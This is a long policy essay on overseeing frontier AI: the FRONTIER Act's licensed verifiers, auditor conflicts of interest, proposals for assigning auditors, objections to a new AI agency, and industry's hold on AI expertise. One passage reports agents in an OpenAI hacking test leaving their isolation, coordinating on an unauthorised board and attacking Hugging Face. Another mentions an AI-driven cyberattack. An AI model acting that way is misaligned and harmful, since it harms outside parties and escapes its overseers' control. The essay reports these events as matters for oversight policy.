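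Daniel King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, considers the bill the most promising federal proposal so far, partly because it licenses verifiers instead of fixing technical standards in statute. But someone in government still has to recognise a good method and notice when it has become obsolete. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, identifies that office as the bill's weak point. The bill gives the Under Secretary 180 days to write the licensing rules. It has the Commerce Secretary appoint the Under Secretary, which offers no protection against political pressure.

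A very large developer "shall retain" a licensed verifier, which it chooses itself. The section on verifiers has no clause about payment. Under the section on yearly audits, a company may pay its auditor as long as the payment does not depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The Under Secretary would write rules on verifiers' conflicts of interest and require verifiers to report their funding. Those rules might cover fees, but if they don't, the developer would presumably pay the verifier it hires.

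The bill gives verifiers strong rights once they are hired. They could ask for unredacted records, systems and staff interviews, subject to reasonable security measures, and would have to report any serious limit on what they saw. At least every six months, they would send a report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer would have no formal chance to soften the findings first.

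After receiving a verifier's report, the developer has 14 days to tell the verifier what it has done or intends to do about the recommendations. The verifier then has seven days to say whether that is enough. Within 30 days of the report, the developer must send the government a summary that includes the verifier's opinion and publish a redacted copy of the report. A developer that withholds access or skips one of these steps risks a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

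The bill has no comparable penalty for failing to fix an ordinary deficiency. A verifier could conclude that a developer's safeguards were inadequate, and the developer could disagree, publish the report and carry on. If the verifier thought the danger was imminent, however, it would have to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the Secretary could then suspend or restrict development, release or internal use of the model. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order 90 days, and renewal would require a new finding. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day.

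Even Fathom, which welcomed the bill, wants the government to have more ways of making companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes the bill for leaving release decisions to developers and giving whistleblowers no channel for reporting violations. The lack of a channel matters for auditing because an employee may know about a failed test that never reached the verifier, and an auditor can only ask for records it has some reason to suspect exist.

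Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, contends that outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports. His bill would send models to the National Security Agency before release. The government could give clearances to private verifiers, as it does to defence contractors. Finding enough capable verifiers may be harder, and the FRONTIER Act allows for this. The duty to hire a verifier starts up to a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one able to take on the work, so it never starts if no suitable verifier appears.

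### An auditor with a client to please

The main objection to this model is that an auditor chosen and paid by its client has a reason to keep the client happy. Suppose a verifier expects $15 million in future fees from a developer, and reporting a serious problem raises the chance that the developer will replace it from 10% to 50%. The verifier's expected loss of fees rises from $1.5 million to $7.5 million, so reporting the problem has an expected cost of $6 million.

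This pressure can affect an evaluation even if nobody lies. Evaluating an AI system involves many judgement calls, such as how long to keep trying to break a safeguard or whether to treat one alarming result as a fluke. A firm with $6 million at stake may make a few more of them in the client's favour. The bill's ban on tying payment for yearly audits to their results would not remove this pressure, because the firm could still lose its next contract.

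Supporters reply that a verifier could also lose its licence. If the licence is worth $60 million to the firm, hiding the problem makes financial sense only if it raises the chance of losing the licence by less than ten percentage points. Frequent government checks of verifiers' work could easily raise the chance by more than that, but investigating only after disasters probably could not, since most undisclosed weaknesses never lead to one. The bill would let the Under Secretary order extra assessments to reproduce or validate a verifier's findings, which is the right kind of power, but it does not require any particular number of checks.

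The bill also weakens the deterrent effect of lawsuits. Licensed verifiers would be immune from suits over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed, unless a victim could show by clear and convincing evidence that the verifier's wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Immunity may be necessary to persuade anyone to enter the market, because one claim could bankrupt a small firm, but it would also protect verifiers that were merely careless.

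California's AB 1405, also from 2025, would address misconduct differently, by having AI auditors enrol with the state and letting the public report those who behave badly. A register makes it easier to trace a dishonest auditor, but clients would still pay their own auditors.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on whether this conflict of interest can be fixed comes from pollution control in India. The state of Gujarat required certain factories to choose and pay outside firms to audit their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported a two-year experiment with 473 factories. They randomly selected 233 for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

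Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent technical staff to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements, a procedure known as back-checking. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but back-checks showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just under the legal limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant's reading as within the limit. Plants responded to the more accurate audits by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, even though the legal limits stayed the same. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

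In Gujarat the old system missed at least 52 of every 59 violations, or 88%. If the skilled AI evaluator in the earlier table suppressed 88% of its warnings, its pass would lower the chance of danger only from 10% to about 9.2%, barely better than the 9.5% after a pass from the honest but unskilled agency. Private testers can therefore lose almost all of their technical advantage if their clients have enough influence over them.

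The experiment also supports private auditing, because it improved the results without creating a public corps of inspectors. Auditors that worked under both systems behaved better when the new rules applied, which suggests that incentives mattered more than the firms' character. But the study cannot separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and back-checks, so a legislature that adopted only one of them should not expect the full benefit.

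The Gujarat remedy would be harder to apply to frontier AI for two reasons. First, two measurements of the dust from a chimney should give similar results, but two competent teams may disagree about whether a model's failure to build a weapon shows that it lacks the ability. Back-checks would need staff skilled enough to tell honest disagreement from a result skewed to suit the developer, and a public testing body is an obvious place to find them. Second, Gujarat had hundreds of plants, but there are only about five frontier developers, so an auditor assigned to one at random still knows who its future clients and employers are likely to be.

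### Taking the choice away from the developer

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse based on the same idea. It would accredit private auditors against minimum standards, collect fees from industry and assign an auditor to each audit. Developers would still fund the work, but they could no longer reward a lenient auditor with the next contract. In the earlier example, if a bad finding no longer changes the auditor's chance of dismissal, its expected cost to the auditor falls from $6 million to zero.

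Nicholas Garcia, who wrote the proposal with Caroline Siegel Singh, had already praised the FRONTIER Act in an analysis for Public Knowledge. Rep. Lori Trahan's office circulated that analysis under a headline calling the bill "the best proposal (so far)". The clearinghouse would fill the bill's largest gap. Garcia and Siegel Singh think that federally supervised private auditors have become more important because recent Supreme Court rulings will erode the neutrality of federal agencies. But the clearinghouse would also be federal, so its own neutrality would need some protection.

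Another problem is that the fees would be "opt-in", so companies may also be free to stop paying. Pooling the fees prevents one developer from punishing one auditor, but if two of the five largest developers withheld their money because they disliked the auditors' findings, there would be less money for all the auditors. A compulsory levy would prevent this. The fund could also help new auditing firms start up, which matters because random assignment achieves little when only one or two firms are qualified.

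Trahan moved in the same direction on 19 November 2026, when she circulated a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act. Her version would guarantee evaluators access and have the government assign them to developers. It would also add corrective orders, which would let officials require repairs before a danger became imminent. These changes address the two main complaints here, that the developer picks its own examiner and that it can ignore a bad report that doesn't show imminent danger. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, add that the new version would require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement.

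Trahan's revision would also keep stricter state laws and override only weaker ones. The July version would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risk. According to its sponsors' summary, the clause targets laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte defends a single national standard as preventing a patchwork of state rules. A patchwork is costly for developers, but it gives some protection against capture, because a company that wins over the federal licensing office would still have to meet Illinois' requirements.

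Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the start of December, and Trahan may go ahead without him. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported on 26 November that she had released a summary but no bill text. Much will depend on details a summary can leave out, such as whether the government would also set the evaluators' fees.

### Private evaluators by invitation

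While Congress debates, private evaluators work inside AI companies by agreement. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for frontier developers to embed third-party evaluators and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. An embedded evaluator can follow a model through development and may notice problems that a test just before release would miss. The SAFE draft described earlier would give this role to government employees. Under the companies' pledges, the evaluators would be private, and a company could withdraw their access.

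On 29 September six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord with President Trump that included an external auditor for each company, along with internal controls and a board committee. According to the Associated Press, Trump described this as the firms agreeing to "self-police". The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so an auditor could not rely on it to overcome a company's refusal. It could still help by creating demand for auditors and giving them experience before any law requires their work.

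A month earlier, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, had shown how much a private evaluator can learn when a company does cooperate. In July, during an OpenAI test of hacking ability, agents built on the company's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation*, published on 26 August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR also examined the agents' reasoning and concluded that they seemed to be trying to understand how the test was scored more than to steal the answers.

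No outsider could have worked this out from a public product. METR needed OpenAI's records and had no statutory right to them. METR says it does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, so the $6 million problem does not arise in the same form, but it still needs the companies' permission. As Brundage and colleagues observe, developers usually grant confidential access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. OpenAI gave METR access after an attack that Hugging Face had already made public, when OpenAI had good reason to want an outside account. A private evaluator would find it harder to get the same records before anyone outside the company knew that something had gone wrong.

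## The case against creating a new agency

Licensed verifiers would still need a government office to approve them and check their work. Ball accepts that role for government but opposes a central AI regulator. Other critics, such as Dickinson, want no new agency at all, and the Trump administration largely agrees with them. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks Congress not to create "any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI" and to rely on existing regulators and industry-led standards instead.

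Critics oppose a new agency for different reasons, some of which conflict. Some expect AI companies to control it, while others expect the agency to bully the companies.

### A single target

Ball's objection to a central regulator draws on public choice economics, which explains what regulators do by the incentives of the officials, lobbyists and politicians involved. Ball thinks capture often happens without corruption, through routine contact with companies and deference to their greater knowledge. An AI agency would be especially vulnerable to capture because it would have to recruit many of its experts from the industry.

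Ball worries about other lobbies as well as AI companies. AI threatens the income of lawyers, doctors, teachers, banks and media companies, which include some of the most powerful interest groups in American politics. He fears that a general AI regulator would become a "legal chokepoint" where any of these groups could try to slow the technology down. For example, lawyers might ask it to require that a licensed lawyer review every contract an AI system drafts. Ball considers such disputes political and wants elected legislators to settle them in the open. He also points out that a government regulator is a monopoly, so if it performs badly, nobody can turn to a competitor.

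Dickinson argues that hiring experts would not solve the problem. Even a skilled official would have to ask the company how customers use a system, how engineers adjust it after release and how the company weighs one risk against another.

Dickinson's main example is California's Consumer Privacy Act of 2018. A wealthy property developer had funded a ballot initiative for strong privacy rights, and legislators rushed to pass their own law to head it off, using some wording from lobbyists and industry insiders. One early definition of personal information threatened many small advertising firms but let the big platforms argue that the law did not cover them. When the state later created a privacy agency, large technology companies commented on its draft rules, paid for white papers and hired former officials. Dickinson concludes that the real alternative to the status quo is "whatever Google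 might wish the law to be". His conclusion is too strong even for this example, because he accepts that the law meaningfully expanded users' rights.

Supporters of an agency can also cite this story. The most damaging part happened in a legislature, before the privacy agency existed, so it offers little support for leaving these questions to legislators. Californian lawmakers had few disinterested experts to tell them what effect the lobbyists' wording would have. In-house experts might not have stopped the lobbyists, but they could have explained who stood to gain from the wording.

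Dickinson's point about context also matters more for weighing a model's benefits against its risks than for testing it. A tester can find out whether a model will guide someone through making a pathogen without knowing much about the developer's customers, but an official who has to decide whether the model's benefits outweigh that danger needs to know a great deal about those customers.

The many lobbies Ball lists make it less likely that AI developers would always get their way. Stigler's theory works best when one organised industry faces an unorganised public, but hospitals and lawyers are organised too. If they competed with developers for influence over the agency, its decisions might be poor but still not the ones developers wanted. An agency that only tested models for dangerous abilities would also have little to offer most of these groups, because it could not, for example, require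 people to hire a lawyer.

Ball's practical objections are harder to answer. He doubts that Congress would pay for a good regulator even if both parties supported it. His example is the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the limits on AI chip exports that began in October 2022. These limits have often had bipartisan support, but as of early 2025 Congress had not given the bureau enough money to enforce them properly, and its staff worked with outdated computer systems. An AI agency in the same condition would have to rely on the companies for many of its facts, even if its staff were honest. Ball also expects government to be slow to adopt AI, which he thinks any competent overseer will need.

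He adds that companies would be reluctant to share commercial secrets with a government that might use them in an enforcement case. An agency could separate its testers from its enforcement officials, but the testers would still have to pass on serious warnings. Developers would know this, so the separation could not fully reassure them.

Ball does not list hiring among the problems unique to government, and he concedes that by most accounts the US and UK institutes hired capable staff. His case against a government agency that tests AI is therefore weaker than his case against a regulator with broad powers. The history of nuclear, drug and aviation regulators is better evidence than theory of how often such powers lead to capture.

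### Rules that shut out smaller rivals

Large developers have asked for regulation since the Senate hearing of May 2023, and critics suspect they want it because it would hurt their competitors. The campaign group Americans for Prosperity made this argument in *Congress should not create Sam Altman’s regulatory moat for AI*, published the week of the hearing.

The suspicion has a sound economic basis, because much of the cost of a licence does not depend on the size of the company. Suppose an application costs $20 million in tests, lawyers and staff time. That is 0.05% of revenue for a developer with revenue of $40 billion, but half for a start-up with revenue of $40 million. When the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic converged on regulation in July 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) noted that their companies already had the lawyers, security teams and government contacts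 to get through a complicated certification process.

Licensing would be especially hard on developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A regulator can order a company to switch off a model that runs on the company's own servers, but nobody can recall copies already downloaded. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that Amodei treats this as a safety problem, since the developer can no longer update the safeguards or stop misuse. Supporters of open models value this same lack of control, because it means no single company can decide who uses them.

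Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who worked at Meta until the end of 2025 and championed its open Llama models, has made the accusation most bluntly. In a post quoted by Futurism, he named Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as the people "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry". He later accused Anthropic of using questionable studies to scare politicians into passing rules that would disadvantage open models, after the company publicised a cyberattack that it said AI had carried out almost alone. According to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*, Trump's adviser David Sacks has accused the company of a similar strategy.

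In October 2024 Paul Winfree, a former budget official in the first Trump administration, extended the charge of regulatory capture to the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI), which only evaluated models. Leading AI companies had just written to Congress in support of giving the institute a basis in law. In National Review's *How the Biden-Harris Administration Created an Unlawful AI Regulatory Agency*, Winfree called this "classic regulatory capture" and wrote that the companies were trying to choose their own regulator and could use it to stifle competition. He also complained that the administration had diverted $10 million to the institute from a fund for upgrading government technology, and that Congress had never authorised the institute, though Congress could have dealt with that complaint by passing the law the companies wanted.

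Winfree treats the companies' support as a warning sign. How strong a sign it is depends on how often companies also support rules that don't favour them. In a hypothetical set of 100 proposed rules, 30 would mainly shield large companies and 70 would mainly protect the public. A company backs 27 of the 30 rules that shield large companies. If it also backs 35 of the 70 that protect the public, 27 of the 62 rules it backs would mainly shield large companies. Its support therefore raises the chance that a rule is of this kind from 30% to 44%, which is a reason to look harder at the rule but not to reject it. If the company backs only seven of the 70 protective rules, the chance rises to 79%, and Winfree's suspicion is much better founded.

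Nobody has good figures on how often companies support regulation to block competitors, and they have other reasons to support it. They may want one national rule instead of many state rules, or fear that a careless rival will cause a disaster that leads to harsher rules for everyone. Their leaders may also believe what they say about the danger. Companies have also lobbied against regulation out of self-interest. By December 2023, technology firms were on both sides of the argument over open models, according to The Star's *AI's future could be 'open-source' or closed* (2023). Ball, who opposes a central regulator, wrote in 2025 that technology companies had been "remarkably unlikely" to lobby for barriers against competitors in recent decades.

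A company's stance on particular clauses reveals more than its support for regulation in general. In Dickinson's California example, industry groups worked on the privacy bill's definitions and exemptions rather than trying to kill it. The heads of several AI companies now say that governments should supervise them, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) finds it unclear how much oversight they would accept. The voluntary accord they signed with Trump in September does not settle that question.

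Lawmakers can also write rules that spare small companies. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommends aiming a law on frontier AI at large developers rather than at particular models or uses. Ball agrees, because a threshold based on the model covers more and more small firms as today's frontier models become ordinary. The FRONTIER Act partly follows this approach by requiring outside audits only of developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI. A start-up could compete without paying for an audit, but one trying to catch up with the leaders might reach the threshold long before it made a profit.

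The objection has less force against an agency that only evaluates models, because it cannot keep a small company out of the market if nobody needs its permission to release a model. It could still help large companies indirectly. Customers might start to insist on government-tested models, and if the agency had time to test only the best-known developers' models, their rivals would lose business. Tests designed around the leading companies' methods could also later become the basis for a licence.

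An agency can have authority without issuing licences. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024) rejects AI licences as impractical and anti-competitive but still calls for a dedicated regulator to set and enforce standards. Small companies would have to meet those standards but would not need approval before selling anything.

### Courts and the regulators that already exist

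R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”* bases its case against a new agency on the need for expertise in the fields where AI is used. A bank examiner knows what a discriminatory loan looks like, and a medical regulator knows what counts as an acceptable risk in surgery. Staff at an AI agency might understand the software in both cases and still misjudge the loan or the operation. Governments usually create an agency to bring together one kind of expertise, and R Street doubts that "AI" is one kind. The United States has never had a regulator for software or computers in general.

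Policy analyst Adam Thierer argued in congressional testimony that digital technologies were "born free" and that government dealt with problems as they arose (Thierer 2024). He sees this approach as one reason for America's success with the internet. An agency set up in advance has to guess what the problems will be.

Dickinson thinks that courts can handle most of the rest. If a self-driving car crashes because of a design flaw, the manufacturer is liable under the ordinary law on defective products. If the driver was careless, the driver is liable. The harder cases are those in which nobody can find the fault, such as a car that swerves to avoid an obstacle that isn't there. He lists several ways in which judges could deal with them:

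- They could leave the loss where it falls and let insurance cover it.
- They could hold the manufacturer liable without proof of fault, as they already do for manufacturing defects.
- They could presume carelessness when an accident is of a kind that seldom happens without it, so that the manufacturer has to prove that it took care.
- They could compare the AI system's safety record with the average for all humans and machines doing the same task.

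Toyota's sudden-acceleration cases show that courts can act while the technical facts remain in dispute. NASA's engineers found no electronic cause in 2011. A federal court in California still let the lawsuits continue in 2013, although the plaintiffs' expert could not identify a precise software bug with certainty.

The Toyota case can also be used to argue for a new agency. The road-safety agency already knew a great deal about cars, but it still had to borrow software engineers. Banking and medical regulators might similarly need someone who can get a model to do things its developer didn't know it could do. That skill is much the same across industries, which helps answer R Street's question about what expertise an AI agency would have. One shared team could provide it to every regulator, and each regulator would still judge the loans or medical operations itself.

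Before its release, a general-purpose model also does not clearly fall under any existing regulator. It has no customers yet, so nobody knows whether people will use it to write loan letters or to plan an attack. By the time its uses bring it under a sector's regulator, anyone who wants to misuse it may already have it. Ball has doubts about regulators, but he rejects a system that only polices uses. He imagines AI agents committing 10,000 successful frauds in a day. Under such a system, the police would have to pursue each one, and the developer would have little or no duty to prevent more.

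Lawsuits are also a weaker deterrent when the possible harm exceeds what the company is worth. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion has a model with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, so a $1 billion safeguard that removes the danger is well worth buying. But the developer can lose no more than it has, so its expected loss is only $100 million, and it saves money by leaving the safeguard out. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap, but an insurer would need someone trustworthy to assess the model's danger.

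Courts also need independent AI experts. A plaintiff who claims that a developer was careless has to find an expert witness who understands frontier models and does not depend on the industry. If companies have captured most of the expertise, such a witness will be hard to find. Calo's proposed robotics commission would have helped by filing briefs with its own technical advice, so public experts and liability law can work together.

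Congress could also strengthen liability without creating an agency. Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would let people sue a developer in federal court when its AI system causes harm by doing something that would be unlawful if a person did it. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* doubts that the bill would get past Trump. By contrast, one clause in the White House framework would stop states from penalising developers when other people break the law with their models. Depending on its wording, that clause could rule out some of the legal remedies that are supposed to make an agency unnecessary.

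The White House does accept that part of the government needs its own expertise. The same framework asks Congress to ensure that national security agencies have enough "technical capacity" to understand what frontier models can do. Democrats are also considering ways to use existing bodies. Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop enforceable safety standards, along with independent audits before release. The disagreement over existing regulators is therefore often more about which officials should understand AI, and what they may do with that knowledge, than about whether officials should understand it at all.

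### What a government might do with the expertise

An agency could be independent of AI companies and still be dangerous, because governments have interests of their own. Officials who can find out how a model might break into a power station also know something about how to use it to do so.

The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* supports both uses. It argues that only the federal government can fully assess AI systems for abilities that matter to national security, and it calls on Congress to fund CAISI better and protect its mission from political turnover. It also calls for AI experts in government to speed up the adoption of AI and make federal agencies "more agile, lethal". Supporters of public testing may welcome the proposal for CAISI without noticing that the same hiring drive could serve the push for adoption.

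Licensing would add surveillance, because a government can't stop people from training unlicensed frontier models without knowing who is using large amounts of computing power. TIME's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI* reports Thierer's view that this would take "Orwellian" levels of monitoring. The monitoring could be fairly narrow today, since only a few companies can afford such training and their data centres are hard to hide. But Ball estimates that any AI capability becomes roughly ten times cheaper within about a year. If that continued, a model that cost $1 billion to train today could be matched for $10 million in two years and $1 million in three. A regulator that wanted to control the capability, and not just the most expensive models, would have to watch far more people every year.

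Dickinson is more concerned about pressure on companies that officials dislike. No agency can pursue every violation, so officials must choose cases and may single out those companies. More detailed rules make it easier to find one that a disfavoured company has broken. The company may not get a neutral hearing either, because agencies hire, pay and promote many of the administrative judges who review their decisions.

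Governments have already put pressure on AI companies without a specialised regulator. Reason's *Trump just released a framework to govern AI* (2026) describes a company that received a "supply chain risk" designation after refusing a demand. TechCentral.ie reports that LeCun described an American ban on distributing Anthropic's most advanced models as a tool of power. In his telling, Anthropic had gone from trying to capture the government to being subject to its power. A company can win influence over one government office and still face pressure from another.

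Proponents can reply that the government can already blacklist a supplier or restrict exports without a new agency, and that without independent experts it will use these powers with less knowledge and less fear of contradiction. A civilian body that publishes its methods and results would let outsiders check a claim that a company's model is dangerous, whereas much of that evidence would be secret if only intelligence and defence agencies had the experts. The White House framework avoids a new regulator by placing AI expertise in national security agencies, but this does little to calm fears about surveillance or military use.

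The framework asks Congress to stop the government from coercing AI providers to ban, compel or alter content for partisan reasons, and to give Americans a way to seek redress. Ball welcomed this part. The protection is useful but covers only content, so it would not help a company under pressure to let its model choose military targets.

Publication is also only a partial answer. Officials can use even a fair and accurate report to hurt one company if they never order a report on its rival. An agency could reduce this risk by testing every developer above the same threshold on the same schedule, and by leaving government purchasing and military work to others. CAISI's experience is relevant to whether politicians would respect those limits.

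### Which objections depend on the design

Any agency with real expertise would face two of these dangers. It would have to learn a good deal from the companies, through the people it hired or the information it requested, so some risk of capture would remain even if it could only give advice. What its staff learned about dangerous AI abilities could also help other parts of the government use them.

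Most of the other objections apply only to agencies with particular powers. An agency could become a legal chokepoint only if it could attach conditions to products. Only a licensing requirement, or something that works like one, could keep small rivals off the market or make it necessary to search for unlicensed training. The argument for relying on existing regulators counts mainly against an agency that would take over their work, and much less against one that would lend them engineers.

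An agency that only evaluates AI models avoids much of the criticism, but developers can ignore its findings. Lawmakers who want to give it more power have to choose which risks to accept, because reducing one can increase another. For instance, testing models in classified government facilities would make it harder for companies to influence the testers, but also harder for the public to see what the government was doing with the results.

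## How far AI companies hold the expertise, and whether it biases experts

Whichever design a government chose, it would need people who understand frontier models, and it would have to decide how far to trust them. Economists have measured fairly well where AI researchers work, but nobody has measured nearly as well whether working for an AI company, or taking its money, changes what a researcher tells the public. The concentration of experts in companies doesn't prove that their advice is biased, because a field could have most of its experts in companies and still get honest advice from them, or have most of them in universities and be badly compromised.

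### Where AI researchers work

The best data come from *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026), which followed 42,000 AI researchers in the United States over two decades. It matched researchers in a large database of academic publications to Census Bureau records of their employers and quarterly earnings. Employment records still cover people who join a company and stop publishing, whereas earlier studies that tracked researchers through their publications tended to lose them.

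By 2019, 68% of these researchers worked in industry, up from 48% in 2001. The pay gap between industry and academia widened most at the top. In 2001 the top 1% earned about $595,000 a year in industry and $301,000 in academia, in 2015 dollars. By 2021 the figures were $1.94 million and $392,000, so the gap had grown from about $294,000 to about $1.5 million. The true gap is probably larger, because the records leave out unexercised stock options and capital gains.

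The 68% figure is a good measure of how many researchers work outside universities, but it does not reliably show how many depend on frontier developers. Akcigit and colleagues count every employer other than a university or college as industry, including hospitals and banks as well as AI companies. Their sample also leaves out engineers who have never written an academic paper, and many of the people who build frontier models may be among them.

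Some AI researchers who stay in universities also depend on industry. Between 2017 and 2021, 11.5% of academic AI researchers held more than one job, up from 9.9% in the years before. This is an undercount because the records omit most consulting fees.

Akcigit and colleagues also compared researchers who left academia for industry with researchers of the same age and field who moved between universities, so that everyone in the comparison had been willing to change jobs. Three years after the move, those who had gone into industry were writing about 65% fewer papers than the comparison would predict and obtaining more than six times as many patents. They also earned 63% more. The rise in patents started from a low base, and the chance that a researcher obtained any patent in a given year rose by only six percentage points. The two groups' output had not been diverging before the move, which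 makes it more likely that the new job caused much of the change, though some researchers may have chosen industry because they were tired of writing papers.

For a government, the fall in publishing matters more than the pay. By the end of the period, industry employed more than two-thirds of the researchers but accounted for only 32% of AI papers. An official who reads the research literature therefore mostly reads work by academics, while many of the people who know the newest systems publish little. This loss of information is not bias, since a company scientist who rarely publishes may still answer a direct question truthfully.

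Universities have recently lost a smaller share of new AI PhDs to industry. According to Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the share going into industry in the United States and Canada fell from 77% in 2022 to 65% in 2024, while the number taking academic jobs rose from 79 to 145. Stanford HAI says academia absorbed all of the growth in new PhDs, but its own chart shows that academia took most of it, 66 of the 80 additional graduates.

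Universities can evidently still attract young AI researchers, but it is less clear whether they can keep them. Akcigit and colleagues found that 6.6% of academic AI researchers under 40 left for industry in 2021. If that rate held and nobody came back, about 29% of the 2024 recruits would leave for industry within five years. A few hundred graduates a year will also take a long time to change a workforce in which industry already employed some 18,000 AI researchers in the 2010s. Only nine of the 2024 graduates went to work for a government.

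### Access and computing power

Even if industry employs two-thirds of AI researchers, thousands work elsewhere, which is more than a testing agency would need. Their main problem is that they lack access to frontier models and enough computing power to study them.

Stanford HAI counts 95 notable AI models released in 2025. Companies built 87 of them on their own and five with universities, and academia built one by itself. The research group Epoch AI picks the models by hand, so the exact share is debatable, but no plausible change to the list would close the gap. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also stopped disclosing basic facts about several of their largest models, such as the amount of training data.

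Suppose a university scientist wants to know whether a new model could help someone break into a bank. She can pay to use the public version and record its answers. If the model refuses, she can't tell whether it lacks the skill or has a safeguard that a clever attacker could remove. If it does well on a standard test, she can't tell whether the test questions were in its training data. The developer could settle both points by giving her a version without safeguards and letting her search the training data. Without the developer's help, she would have to train a comparable model herself, which her university cannot afford.

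A company can influence a researcher's work without paying her, by deciding which data she can see. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, argue that this sets research on technology apart from most other sciences of global problems, because the data come from the industry that governments might regulate based on the findings. Climate scientists, by contrast, can measure sea temperatures without an oil company's permission.

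Open models narrow the gap somewhat. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4 and gets comparable results on several benchmarks. Outsiders can examine such a model in detail and learn a lot about how to test AI systems, but they can't infer from it whether a company's unreleased model has a particular dangerous ability.

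This weakens any plan that relies on hiring alone. An agency that recruited only university scientists would have staff who had taken little money from AI companies, but they would still need the companies' cooperation for the most important part of their work. METR could reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face because OpenAI opened its records. If OpenAI had refused, more researchers would not have made up for the missing records.

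### What sponsorship does to medical research

Medicine offers the best evidence on whether a sponsor's money changes findings. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, researchers can measure the effect there because most reports of clinical trials declare who paid, and many trials test similar treatments in similar ways. Since the mid-1990s, researchers have published hundreds of studies that sort trials by sponsor and compare the results.

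*Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review from Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, brought together 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies with others, covering more than 8,000 trials. It expresses the differences as risk ratios. A ratio of 1.27 means an outcome was 27% more common in industry-sponsored studies than in others.

| Outcome | Risk ratio for industry-sponsored studies | 95% confidence interval |
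|---|---|---|
| Found that the product worked | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 |
| Reached a favourable overall conclusion | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Had conclusions that agreed with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |
| Had a low risk of bias from blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 |

If 50 out of 100 independently funded trials found that a drug worked, about 64 out of 100 industry-funded trials would. The reviewers rated the evidence for this difference as moderate quality and the evidence on overall conclusions as low quality.

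Sponsored trials were no less rigorous than the others by the usual standards, and were more likely to have satisfactory blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received the treatment). Reviewers applying their normal checks would therefore have missed whatever tilted the findings. The tilt may have come from choices such as which rival drug to test against, which outcomes to emphasise, and whether to publish at all. This is a bad sign for AI, because evaluators of frontier models have at least as many such choices to make and far fewer agreed standards for making them.

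Companies choose which trials to sponsor, however, and may mainly fund trials of drugs they have good reason to expect will work, so part of the 27% may reflect sound judgement about drugs. Cochrane's reviewers nevertheless conclude that sponsorship leads to more favourable findings. The mismatch between results and conclusions supports them, since picking better drugs would not explain why the conclusions are more favourable than the data.

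The size of the effect varies a great deal. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* looked at 409 prominent trials with industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor's product in 92% of the trials that industry funded alone and 80% of those that also had another funder. The odds ratio is 2.9, but 92% is only 1.15 times 80%. In nutrition, *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) cites an analysis in which studies funded entirely by industry were seven times as likely as studies without industry money to reach a favourable rather than unfavourable conclusion.

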